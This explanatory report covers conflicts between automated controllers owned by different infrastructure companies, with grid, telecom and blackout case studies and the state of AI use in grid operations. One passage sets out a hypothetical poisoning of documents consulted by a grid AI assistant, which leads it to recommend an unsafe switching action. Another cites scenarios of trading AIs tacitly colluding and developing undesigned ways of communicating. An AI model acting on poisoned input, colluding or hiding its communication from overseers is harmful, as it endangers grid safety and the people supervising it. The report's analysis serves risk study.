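# Resolving conflicts between AI controllers run by different infrastructure companies

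## What does it mean for two infrastructure controllers to conflict?

Automatic controllers make most of the moment-to-moment adjustments in power grids, telephone networks and other infrastructure. A controller is a device or program that measures a physical system and changes it to meet an objective. Each controller has an operator, the company or public body that owns or runs it and is responsible for it. Many operators share the same grid, and two of their controllers conflict when an action that serves one controller's objective works against the other's. Most of these conflicts only cost somebody money, but some contribute to a cascade, a series of failures in which each one overloads or disturbs something else and causes the next. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, expect more such conflicts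 as utilities and their customers each use their own AI systems on the same grid.

A simulated battery in the Scottish town of Stevenston gives a small example of such a conflict. The town draws up to 13.3 megawatts (MW) over two local power lines and has no sizeable generator of its own. In *Can battery deployment avoid network reinforcement in an unbundled electricity system*, Brush (2025) simulated a 3 MW battery there, controlled by trading software that buys electricity when the wholesale price is low and sells when it is high. Britain has a single wholesale price. On many summer and autumn days in the 2022 data, that price fell around midday, mostly because solar panels elsewhere were meeting part of the demand, and the software charged the battery at about one o'clock. But Stevenston has no solar farm and its demand barely dips at midday, so the charging added to the flow on lines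 that were already busy. A program protecting those lines would have ordered the battery to discharge at the same hour.

During a cold, still spell in winter, the same software charged at night and discharged in the late afternoon, when the town's demand was high, which suited the lines well. The software had not changed between October and December. Whether the two objectives clashed depended on the weather and the price.

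### Loops, objectives and setpoints

Both programs in this example are control loops. According to *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, a control loop consists of sensors that take measurements, a controller that interprets them and works out a response, and actuators such as valves, switches and motors that carry it out. The response changes the next measurement, and the loop runs again.

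The trader's loop measures prices and the energy left in the battery. To earn revenue, it sends the battery a setpoint, which is the value a controller orders a device to hold, such as "charge at 3 MW". The grid company's loop would measure the flow on the lines and send its own setpoint to keep that flow below what the lines can safely carry. The battery can hold only one of the two setpoints. The setpoint also doesn't show why it was sent, since a trader buying at a low price and a grid company absorbing surplus wind power could both send "charge at 3 MW".

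### What a grid has to keep in balance

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand every second. Frequency shows how closely they match. All the conventional generators in a connected region spin in step, at a speed corresponding to 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, they slow down and the frequency falls. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces grid reliability standards, compares frequency to the water level in the shared tanks of linked waterworks. Like that level, frequency is the same throughout the system, so a controller anywhere can read the balance of the whole region from its own connection.

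Two controllers can both measure voltage correctly and disagree about whether anything is wrong. Voltage depends on nearby lines and equipment, so a reading in one place can be a poor guide to the voltage in the next town. Investigators of the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 found that many small solar systems had switched themselves off because of high voltage. Such systems are sensitive to high voltage even when voltage on the long-distance grid is within limits, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*.

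The device that switches equipment off is usually a protection relay, which disconnects a line, a generator or a customer within a fraction of a second when its measurements indicate danger. A relay is designed to protect the equipment it is attached to, without accounting for how the disconnection affects everyone else.

One company may own a grid's long-distance lines, another the local lines, and others the power plants, batteries and factories connected to them. A system operator balances the region's grid and directs these companies. In North America, NERC calls the bodies that do this balancing authorities. Texas and Quebec have one each, while the big eastern and western grids each have many. Reliability coordinators rank above the balancing authorities and oversee wider areas.

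These parties also act at very different speeds. The table follows NERC's ranges for frequency control and adds relays at the fast end and planning at the slow end.

| Time | What acts | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Protection relays disconnect equipment or customers | The equipment's owner or the grid company |
| First seconds to a minute | The momentum of spinning generators; governors, the speed controls on power plants | Power plant owners |
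| 1 to 10 minutes | Central software and staff send plants new setpoints | The system operator |
| 10 minutes to hours | Reserve plants start up; companies trade energy | System operator, plant owners, traders |
| Years | Companies plan and build lines and plants | Grid companies, developers, regulators |

Under European rules, the first automatic frequency response must begin within two seconds and reach full strength within 30, as the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg noted after the Iberian blackout (FAU, 2025). People take minutes to intervene, so the response in the first seconds depends only on settings that companies chose beforehand.

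Controllers at different speeds can undo each other's work, and North American engineers dealt with one such case long ago. Suppose a power plant fails in a neighbouring area. Frequency falls, and within seconds the governors on plants in every area raise output to help. The extra power flows across the border as an export that nobody scheduled. A minute later the system operator's slower software could treat that export as an error and order its plants back down, just when the neighbour needs them. NERC's formula for the number this software steers by, the area control error, prevents that. Leaving out small corrections for meters and clocks, it reads:

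ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B, the frequency bias, is a negative number that estimates how many megawatts an area contributes for each 0.1 Hz of change. If an area has a B of −50 and the frequency drops from 60 to 59.98 Hz, its governors add 10 MW, so the first term is +10. The second term is 10 × 50 × −0.02, or −10. The error is therefore zero, and the software does not adjust the plants' output. This fix depends on every system operator in the region using the same formula, and on NERC requiring it. Traders and local grid companies have no equivalent shared formula or body to require one.

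### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The most useful terms for sorting these cases come from mobile phone networks. The Open RAN specifications let a phone company run control programs from several software makers at once on its radio equipment. One program saves energy, another balances traffic between cells (a cell is the area one antenna covers), and a third keeps calls from dropping. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind the specifications, recognises three types of conflict between such programs.

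In a direct conflict, two controllers order different values for the same setpoint, so anyone who sees both orders can spot the conflict. Slides from the O-RAN Software Community's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023) describe one program moving a phone user out of a crowded cell while another moves the user back to avoid failed handovers. *Primacy Rules Framework* (2025), from ENA, the trade body for grid companies in Britain and Ireland, considers a British generator that has contracted with the national system operator to raise its output and with the local grid company to lower it. If both call at once, the generator cannot meet both requests.

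In an indirect conflict, controllers change different setpoints that affect the same measured result. On a phone network, a program that tilts an antenna to improve coverage can raise the rate of dropped calls, which another program is meant to keep low. In ENA's grid example, the national system operator orders one generator in a district to produce more. The district's exports are already at the limit of what the local substation can carry, so the local company's software, which monitors that limit, automatically turns down a second generator. The district's total output does not change, so the national order achieves nothing, even though neither controller touched the other's device. To predict this, the national operator would have to know which generators share a substation with others that the local software can turn down, and ENA lists that among the information it does not yet collect.

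An implicit conflict is the hardest to see because the controllers adjust different setpoints for different aims, and the link between them is hidden. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) gives the most precise definition, in which one program's parameter alters another's and so shifts a result that only the second program is trying to control. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, describe a traffic-balancing program that pushes phones into neighbouring cells while an energy-saving program cuts the power of the same cells. A similar conflict can arise on Scotland's grid. Scotland had more than 11,000 MW of wind farms at the end of 2022 and a peak demand of around 5,000 MW. On windy days the lines south cannot carry the surplus, so the system operator orders wind farms to cut output.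 Brush's simulated battery kept selling power at such times, and each sale would probably force some wind farm to cut back further. Neither the battery's software, which tracks a price, nor the wind farm, which tracks the wind, takes account of the congested lines between them.

Researchers disagree about how to distinguish indirect conflicts from implicit ones. Wadud and his co-authors call the official definitions unclear, and Wadud (2024) argues that earlier studies mislabelled indirect conflicts as implicit and that this error undermines their methods for detecting either kind. The newest treatment, *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026), defines a conflict as implicit if the observed effect is missing from the catalogue of known links between parameters and results. That seems the right definition for grids, although it means the same conflict can be implicit to one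 company and obvious to another. For example, the system operator knows about the congested lines out of Scotland, but the trader's software has no information about them.

### What separate ownership adds

*COMIX* (2025) applies the telecom scheme's three types only to programs on a single control platform and puts clashes between neighbouring platforms in a separate class. This limit matters here because a phone company can read the orders of every program on its platform, rank the programs and, if all else fails, uninstall one, while a grid has no single owner who can do this.

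Conflicting controllers often belong to different companies by design. Britain, like many countries, separates owning networks from generating and trading electricity, and its rules count a battery as generation. With few exceptions, the network company whose lines a battery overloads is therefore not allowed to own that battery. It can pay the battery's owner for the right to give instructions at certain times. At other times the owner is free to charge and discharge according to the electricity price and has no duty to serve the network. A company with two badly tuned controllers can choose a compromise between them, but two companies with different shareholders and licences first have to agree that a compromise is owed.

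The companies also keep information from each other, because a trading strategy is worth money only while competitors cannot copy it. Brush found that British batteries changed their charging patterns during 2022, presumably as their owners moved from one market to another, which left network planners guessing. Even in telecoms, Wadud and colleagues note, most of the control programs are closed source. They had to generate artificial conflicts because nobody could assemble enough of the real programs in a laboratory. Some information is missing because companies lack the equipment to collect it. German local grid companies know the load on their own lines only roughly, according to a workshop summary from the research institute DIW Berlin (2025), and their measuring technology is often 10 to 15 years behind that of the long-distance grid. Information can also come too late to use. Frank,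 Schieder-Hestermann and Wollbaum (2026) point out in *Großbatteriespeicher effizient integrieren*, a paper from the German energy agency, that many batteries trade until five minutes before delivery. German grid companies need more notice than that to correct overloads through their current process.

When the objectives clash, there may be no arbiter (a person, body or program whose decision settles the matter). ENA describes this as the default in Britain, where neither the national operator nor the local company has priority and each does what its own network requires. In practice, the controller that acts faster or more persistently determines the outcome.

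Conflict can also cost money. When the market schedules more power than the lines can carry, German grid companies pay plants on either side of the bottleneck to change their output, which is called redispatch. Eicke (2026), of the consultancy Neon, estimated that each kilowatt of a large battery saves 44 euros in redispatch costs per year and adds 38, while creating 199 euros of value on the electricity market. Under a grid fee that varied with the time of day, the savings would rise to 74 euros and the added costs would fall to 27, while the market value would fall only to 196. The grid would be 41 euros better off for a loss of 3 euros in market value. Without such a fee, the battery's price signals don't include those 41 euros, so software that maximises revenue won't give up the 3 euros to save them.

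Battery developers can fairly reply that 44 is more than 38. *Germany misses out on large-scale batteries' potential to stabilise grid* (Kyllmann, 2025) reports on an earlier Neon study, funded by a storage developer, which found that a large battery relieves the grid about as often as it burdens it and should not count as a burden. The same study described the relief as purely coincidental. Its finding is a good answer on yearly costs, but it is less useful to the owner of an overloaded line, who has to build for the worst hour of the year and gets no credit for the hours when the battery relieves the line.

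### Neither a fault nor an attack

A malfunction is a failure to do what the design specifies, such as a sensor that misreads or a program that crashes. Engineers can usually find it by testing that controller alone, and its owner can repair it. Controllers that pass such tests can still conflict with each other. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) observes that Open RAN rules already require developers to train and validate their programs before use, and that the programs can still clash once conditions on the live network change. In a conflict, every order comes from someone entitled to give it, whereas in an attack an adversary feeds in false measurements or sends unauthorized orders.

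Conflicts, faults and attacks can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A battery that flips between charging and discharging every few minutes might have a software bug, an intruder or two legitimate customers whose requests conflict, and one company's logs may not be enough to tell which. After the Iberian blackout, early suspicion fell on hackers. Spain's grid operator ruled out a cyberattack within days, and when the European grid operators' association published a report on the sequence of events that autumn, its chair said that nothing in the findings pointed to one (The Sun (Malaysia), *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*). Real failures also mix causes. The association's final report, published in March (ENTSO-E, 2026), did not blame the blackout on a single fault. Its 49-member panel listed many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control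 and differences in how voltage was regulated.

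## How much infrastructure does AI control today?

How much infrastructure AI controls depends on what counts as AI. New York's utility regulator counts any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives people have set, which arguably includes the governors that adjust a power plant's speed. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, also class simple rule-based automation as a type of AI. By those definitions, AI has run infrastructure for decades. The new kind of AI learns its behaviour from data and includes the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

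At the end of 2026, companies that run power grids use machine-learning software mostly to forecast, check documents and advise staff. The software also operates some batteries and data-centre equipment directly. Devices with fixed settings still perform most of the fastest actions on a grid, such as disconnecting a line or a generator. Nobody appears to have documented an infrastructure failure caused by two companies' machine-learning controllers working against each other.

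### Four levels of authority

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) measures a system's autonomy by the range of actions open to it, its power to commit its owner to an action, its speed, the ways people can override it, how tight its limits are, and how much each action restricts later ones. The last measure matters for batteries, because a controller that sells all of a battery's energy at noon has none left for the evening peak.

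These measures suggest a rough scale:

- **Forecasting:** the software produces a number, such as tomorrow's demand, and people or other programs decide what to do with it.
- **Advice:** it recommends an action, and a person accepts or rejects it.
- **Action within set limits:** it sends orders itself, inside bounds that people chose beforehand and a separate system enforces.
- **Action without approval:** it can use the equipment's whole range, and people see the results afterwards.

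A protection relay has the last kind of authority, although it doesn't use machine learning. A controller's sophistication doesn't determine how much it is allowed to do, and most of the machine-learning software in grid companies has little authority.

### Forecasts and advice in the control room

Electricity companies already use deep learning to forecast demand and weather, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas system operator, covers machine learning for forecasts and real-time recommendations to control-room staff. Forecasting software can affect equipment without ever sending it a setpoint, because system operators rely on forecasts when deciding which plants to run.

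Some tools only handle paperwork. PJM, the system operator for a large part of the eastern US, uses a program called HyperQ from Google's Tapestry project to review applications from developers who want to connect new power plants. The program checks, for instance, whether a developer has proved its right to use the site. In Texas, ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for connection planning, according to Walton (2026) in *Machine Learning Curves*.

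California's grid operator brought generative AI closer to live operations. In July 2025 the software company OATI announced a pilot there of its product Genie, which Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) described as the first such deployment by a US grid operator. Genie starts with outage management, which means tracking equipment that is out of service. OATI consulted more than 200 of the grid operator's staff and trained the models on past outages and operating procedures, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*. OATI told Latitude Media that the tool was not really making predictions and was meant to improve how people work in the control room. GovTech, a trade publication, reported that the pilot would be in place by early 2026 and that the grid operator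 would set the criteria for success.

Researchers are building tools with a similar role. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the US national laboratory NLR, presents eGridGPT, which combines a language model with grid simulations to make recommendations to control-room staff. One proposed use is sorting through 1,000 alarms an hour. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department is funding more work of this kind through its Genesis Mission.

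Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the discretion of control-room staff matters more than ever. System operators have a reason to sound cautious, but the uses of AI they list are consistent with Khan's statement. HyperQ and Genie, as their users and makers describe them, don't order power plants to change their output.

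Still, a recommendation can work much like an order if nobody has time to check it. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical example. An attacker alters a document that a grid company's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but appears to follow procedure, and a tired engineer under time pressure accepts it. Other tools reuse the same wrong information, which slows the recovery. The scenario suggests that requiring a human to approve every action is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

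### Software that acts on its own

Google's data-centre cooling is an early example of AI controlling equipment within one company without staff ordering each change. In 2016 the AI only recommended changes, and staff carried them out. By 2018 it was adjusting the cooling directly in several data centres. A local control system checked each instruction against safety limits, and staff could take back control.

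Adjusting a data centre's load to help the grid involves at least two companies. In a May 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of AI chips by a quarter for three hours while demand on the local grid was high. The software slowed or paused computing jobs that could wait. The trial covered only one cluster. Utilities are interested because customers with flexible demand can connect sooner, and Utility Dive reports that Portland General Electric, in Oregon, has invested in AI-powered flexibility for that reason.

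According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, some small, local industrial controllers now also run compact, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. The agencies name no installations, so their account is evidence that such products exist but gives little indication of how many are in use.

Batteries come closest to being run without human approval. By 2020 Tesla's Autobidder software was trading the output of the French company Neoen's Hornsdale battery in South Australia. When the output of German batteries is traded until just before delivery, a person has little time to approve each trade. Utility Dive also lists the aggregation of distributed resources among the uses of deep learning. An aggregator runs many small batteries, solar panels or appliances as one power plant, called a virtual power plant. It is often impossible to tell how much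 of this software uses machine learning, because owners keep their strategies secret and a hand-written trading rule can send a battery exactly the same setpoints as a trained model.

It is also hard to tell how much AI controls phone networks. Open RAN specifications allow control programs to change antenna tilt and transmission power, and some of these programs use machine learning. But most are closed source, and the specifications don't show how many phone companies have switched one on.

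### New York's inquiry into utilities

Regulators often know little more than the public does. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list, within 60 days, every use of AI in their operations and their policies for managing it. Utilities will also have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), which describes the requirement as one of the first of its kind in the country.

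Headlines called this an audit, but it is the start of an inquiry. The inventories fell due in mid-November, and the commission had apparently published no findings by early December. What is public so far is a handful of examples:

- Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI in customer service, inspections and mapping, and to spot equipment problems early.
- National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find spare capacity for large new customers.
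- The New York Power Authority analyses drone images to manage trees and other vegetation near its lines.

*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) also mentions outage modelling. All of these uses inform people's decisions. The commission nevertheless worries that false outputs, cyberattacks and system failures in unfamiliar conditions could threaten the safety and reliability of infrastructure.

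Investigating a conflict between two companies' controllers would take more than an inventory. It would require records from both companies of what information their AI systems used and why they acted, with clocks that agree. An expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities could not work out this information afterwards. The order also covers only utilities, so a battery trader or a data centre that is not a utility could send commands to large equipment without appearing in any inventory.

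### What the cyber agencies advise

The most detailed official advice on AI in infrastructure comes from nine agencies in seven countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC. It covers operational technology, the devices and programs that monitor or change physical processes. The agencies advise owners to limit how much AI actively controls this equipment without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may be too slow for some processes.

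How people should stay involved depends on what the AI does. If it only makes recommendations, staff can review them under their existing procedures for approving changes. If it influences control directly, the agencies urge caution, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. They suggest requiring a person to step in when, for instance, a measurement crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees with the first.

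Every AI-enabled process should also have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before the fallback takes over, and should keep the ability to switch off AI features that vendors build into their products. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it, in which case manual control would not work as a fallback.

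The agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", since these models can invent plausible but false information. The warning does not cover rule-based safety systems, which have long made such decisions. The agencies also list cascading failure among the risks of unreliable AI, because automated actions become more tightly linked.

This guidance is voluntary, unlike the obligations in the EU's AI Act, and is written for a single owner and its suppliers. The agencies don't explain what should happen when two owners have each followed the advice and their controllers still conflict. Fallbacks could add to the difficulty, because when one company's AI hands over to simpler automation, its equipment may start behaving differently, with no warning to neighbouring controllers that had adapted to the old behaviour.

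A human cannot approve what happens in the first seconds of a grid disturbance, so oversight in those seconds consists of choosing the settings beforehand.

### No known failure between learning controllers

The evidence that separately owned controllers can help bring down a grid comes from much simpler devices, which don't need software that learns. Small solar systems switched themselves off in response to high voltage before the Iberian blackout, and the equipment that has disconnected groups of US data centres all at once also acts on preset thresholds. In telecoms, the clearest evidence of programs destabilising each other comes from experiments, where researchers can choose the conditions.

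Research on AI itself has little to add so far. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources on AI and the security of critical infrastructure, in a search that ran to January 2026. Only 23 dealt with failures spreading from one system to another, while 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence. The reviewers call the evidence on spreading failures sparse and attribute this to the difficulty of observing them. They also caution that their counts measure what people have written about, not how often something happens.

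*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes several scenarios in an imagined smart grid. Trading programs could make prices swing by all following the same signal, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. Mixtures of different programs could make markets chaotic, and programs could develop ways of communicating that nobody designed. These scenarios are useful for deciding what to test, but they can't show how likely these outcomes are.

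The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. Few learning controllers have had the authority to cause a large failure, and if two of them had contributed to a small one, the companies involved might not have kept the records to prove it. The history of simpler devices is more informative. It shows that harm depends on what the controllers can do to a shared grid and whether anyone has checked their settings against each other, not on how sophisticated they are.

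### Where different companies' systems already meet

A large battery is the most obvious place where systems run by different companies meet. At Hornsdale, one company owned the battery, another supplied the trading software, and a separate body balanced the grid. A data centre that adjusts its load for the grid would add another company's software.

A shared supplier can also link companies. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, including models that predict changes in grid frequency, and that some of these products may need an internet connection. If several grid companies buy the same model, it could make the same mistake in all of them at once, even if their controllers never conflict. Thapa and colleagues treat such shared models as a way for one fault to reach many organisations.

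Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give the fullest account of what changes when AI systems from different organisations interact. They wrote it at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, for the Australian government, which published it in August. Their subject is the LLM agent, a program that repeatedly plans a step, takes it and observes the result. They sort deployments by how much common governance the agents share:

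| Governance | Who sets the rules | What one organisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | Change or stop any part of the system |
| Federated | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | Control its own agents and rely on the agreement for the rest |
| Open | No central authority | Control its own agents and rely on public infrastructure and collective action |

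The paper's main finding is that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Moving from one organisation's governance to federated governance creates new failures because incentives clash, and the remedies depend increasingly on shared rules. The paper identifies who could act on each risk. Where nobody can, it describes the gap without recommending a policy.

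Reid and colleagues do not claim that their framework applies beyond LLM agents, so it is not direct evidence about battery software or relays, but the comparison is still helpful. Most of a grid looks federated, because companies accept common technical conditions when they connect. But the agreement has gaps. In Britain, for example, no rule sets whether national or local orders take priority.

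## How do correctly working devices black out a grid?

A protection device can do exactly what its owner set it to do and still help bring down a grid, because each line or power plant that disconnects changes the flows and voltages that other devices measure. This happened in the US and Canada on 14 August 2003, when overloaded lines spread the blackout, and in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, when high voltage did. Both blackouts involved equipment from many companies, and official investigators later reconstructed much of each sequence to the second.

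### Three trees in Ohio

The 2003 blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). It began on the network of FirstEnergy, a utility whose lines supply Cleveland and Akron. Two reliability coordinators oversaw this part of the grid, MISO for FirstEnergy and PJM for its neighbour American Electric Power (AEP). At 13:31 a 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland shut down, so FirstEnergy had to bring in more power over long-distance lines. The lines could carry the extra power, but the area had less margin to withstand another loss.

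Two programs that should have warned control room operators were not working that afternoon. MISO's software for estimating the state of the grid had produced poor results since 12:15. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to turn the automatic schedule back on before going to lunch. At FirstEnergy, the alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14, and the company had no second alarm to signal the failure. Its computer staff restarted a server at 15:08 and believed that everything on it was running again, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms still weren't working. These ordinary malfunctions disconnected no lines, but they kept people from responding to what came next.

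Between 15:05 and 15:42, FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt (kV) lines. Each disconnected after touching a tree, the first at only 44% of its rated capacity, the second at 88%, and the third at 93% of its emergency rating. Lines sag as they heat up, and the loss of the first line pushed more current through the second, but the task force blamed overgrown trees rather than excessive sag. A line that touches a tree causes a real short circuit, so the relays on all three lines worked correctly when they cut off a current that could damage the equipment. FirstEnergy had failed to trim the trees adequately, although its five-year trimming cycle was normal for the industry.

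AEP owned part of the third line, Star-South Canton. Its equipment recorded the line briefly disconnecting at 14:27, and AEP phoned FirstEnergy five minutes later. FirstEnergy's staff had no alarm and saw no problem. AEP called again at 15:19 and got the same answer, and AEP's staff began to treat their own relay record as a "fluke".

At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW cut in scheduled electricity trades to relieve the Star-South Canton line. Neither knew that the second of FirstEnergy's lines had already gone out of service. Such cuts normally take 30 to 60 minutes, and Star-South Canton stayed in service for only about six more. The task force calculated that the cut would have made little difference even if it had come in time, because the line was mainly carrying power to local customers. Only disconnecting some of those customers could have reduced the flow enough. FirstEnergy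 and both reliability coordinators had the authority to order that, but none of them understood the situation well enough to do so.

The power then moved onto the 138 kV lines that serve the same cities. Sixteen of these failed from 15:39 onwards, many after sagging into trees or other wires. A faulty circuit breaker at an Akron substation disconnected five at once. Each loss shifted more power onto FirstEnergy's 345 kV Sammis-Star line, one of the last large routes into the area. The line had not touched a tree or short-circuited, but at 16:05:57, when it was carrying more than 120% of its rating, its relay registered the heavy load as a fault and disconnected it.

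### How a distance relay misreads an overload

The Sammis-Star line had a distance relay, the most common kind of protection on long-distance lines. The relay divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current to get the impedance, in ohms. A short circuit draws a large current and pulls the voltage down, so the impedance is low. It is lower for a nearby fault than for a distant one because there is less wire between the relay and the fault. The relay can therefore estimate how far away a fault is without any signal from the other end of the line.

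Engineers divide this range into zones. Zone 1 covers about 80% of the line, and the relay disconnects at once if it detects a fault there. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond, with a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well into the lines beyond, which may belong to another company, and has a longer delay, typically a second or more. It is a backup in case the relay or circuit breaker nearest to the fault fails. But detecting distant faults requires a higher impedance threshold, and the impedance the relay measures on a heavily loaded line can fall below that threshold even when there is no fault.

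A 345 kV line shows how. It has three conductors, or phases, and the voltage between each of them and the ground is 345 divided by the square root of three, or about 199 kV. At a current of 1,000 amperes (A), the relay calculates:

199,000 volts ÷ 1,000 A = 199 ohms

Suppose that neighbouring lines fail, the current rises to 2,500 A and the voltage sinks to 90% of normal, which is about 179 kV:

179,000 volts ÷ 2,500 A ≈ 72 ohms

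If the owner has set zone 3 to reach 80 ohms, the relay treats this load as a distant fault and disconnects the line after the delay. The rise in current and the drop in voltage both lowered the impedance the relay measured.

Real relays also use the phase angle, which is how far the current's rise and fall lags behind the voltage's. The lag is usually small for an ordinary load and large for a short circuit, so a relay can ignore many loads that the simple division would class as faults. Loads and faults are harder to tell apart on a strained grid, because falling voltage often comes with a larger lag.

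The Sammis-Star relay worked as set, but the setting may not have been a good one. An overloaded line usually takes minutes to overheat, so a relay that waits gives people a chance to reduce the load. The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to do this, and its staff did not try to do it manually.

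The companies also used different emergency limits for how much the line could carry. FirstEnergy used 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure of capacity close to megawatts), while AEP, PJM and MISO used 1,076. When PJM phoned at 15:56 to warn that the line was over its emergency limit, FirstEnergy could not confirm it, possibly in part because its own limit was higher.

### Seven minutes from Ohio to New York

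Before the collapse, large amounts of power were flowing across Ohio from plants in the south and west to Michigan and Ontario. After Sammis-Star disconnected, that power shifted to other routes and overloaded those in turn. The cascade moved slowly for three minutes. Then, from 16:08:59, more 345 kV lines in Ohio disconnected, and by 16:10:39 lines in Michigan had also disconnected and Ohio had separated from Pennsylvania. A few seconds later, the northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

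Zone 3 relays, and zone 2 relays that their owners had set to reach as far, disconnected many of the important lines lost before 16:10:38. These relays were responding to overloads, and they acted so fast that the cascade spread well beyond Ohio. Other relays disconnected generators to protect them from violent swings in power and voltage. This was reasonable from each owner's point of view, because an undamaged power plant can restart. The task force found that the relay settings were "certainly not coordinated and integrated" to limit a cascade, "nor were they intended to do so". Each company had protected its own equipment, and nobody had been responsible for checking what all the settings would do together.

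North American regulators later addressed part of this problem with a standard called PRC-023. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US agency that approves NERC's standards, made the first version mandatory through its order *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), almost seven years after the blackout. The standard applies to the owners of lines and power plants and to local grid companies. The sixth version offers several ways to comply. Under the first, a line's relay must not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for a loading period of about four hours. The owner has to check this at 85% of normal voltage and a phase angle of 30 degrees.

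Suppose the 345 kV line in the example is rated at 2,000 A. Its relay must not trip at 3,000 A and 169 kV, which is about 56 ohms. A relay that reaches 80 ohms at that angle fails the test. A relay that passes would not have tripped during the 72-ohm overload, when the line carried 125% of its rating.

However, a relay with a shorter reach may miss some of the distant faults it was supposed to catch as a backup. NERC still requires reliable protection against all faults, so an owner who shortens the reach may have to install another form of backup. PRC-023 gives operators more time to deal with an overload, but it does not remove the overload. In Ohio, that time would have helped only if somebody had known there was a problem.

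### Spain before the collapse

In the Iberian blackout, by contrast, the lines were too lightly loaded. The blackout disconnected all the demand that the two mainland grids were serving, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade site Digital Substation.

Voltage on a long-distance grid depends heavily on reactive power, which is energy that equipment draws from the alternating current and returns many times a second without consuming it. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A power line absorbs reactive power when it carries a lot of current and supplies it when it carries little. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that reactive power does not travel well over long distances. A grid therefore needs equipment that can absorb it in every area where voltage might rise.

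On 28 April wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity, much of it in the southwest. Spain had several means of holding the voltage down, and all of them had weaknesses:

- **Conventional power stations** can absorb more reactive power as voltage rises. Only ten were providing this service, fewer than usual, and few of them were near the southwest's solar plants. Some also absorbed too little. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) notes that plants had to match the required amount at least 75% of the time, that some did not, and that missing the target cost them nothing.
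- **Wind and solar plants** generally ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they kept their reactive power in a constant ratio to their output whatever the voltage was doing. The rules required this. Industry groups quoted by pv Europe stress that renewable plants were not legally allowed to help control voltage at the time.
- **Shunt reactors** are large coils that absorb reactive power. Staff at Red Eléctrica, Spain's system operator, switched them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was in use, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

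Two oscillations in the half hour before the collapse made matters worse. At 12:03 the power flows on the Iberian grid began to swing back and forth about every 1.6 seconds, which investigators traced to the electronic controls of a renewable plant in southern Spain. At 12:19 a second, slower swing began, in which generators at opposite ends of Europe alternately sped up and slowed down against each other. Engineers had known about this slower pattern for years.

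To counter the swings, Red Eléctrica and its French counterpart, RTE, followed a procedure they had agreed on beforehand. They cut exports to France and changed the control mode of a direct-current link between the two countries. Red Eléctrica also put ten lines back into service and disconnected some reactors, because voltage had dipped during the swings. With less power spread over more lines, each line carried less and absorbed less reactive power, so the measures taken against the swings added to a second problem, rising voltage.

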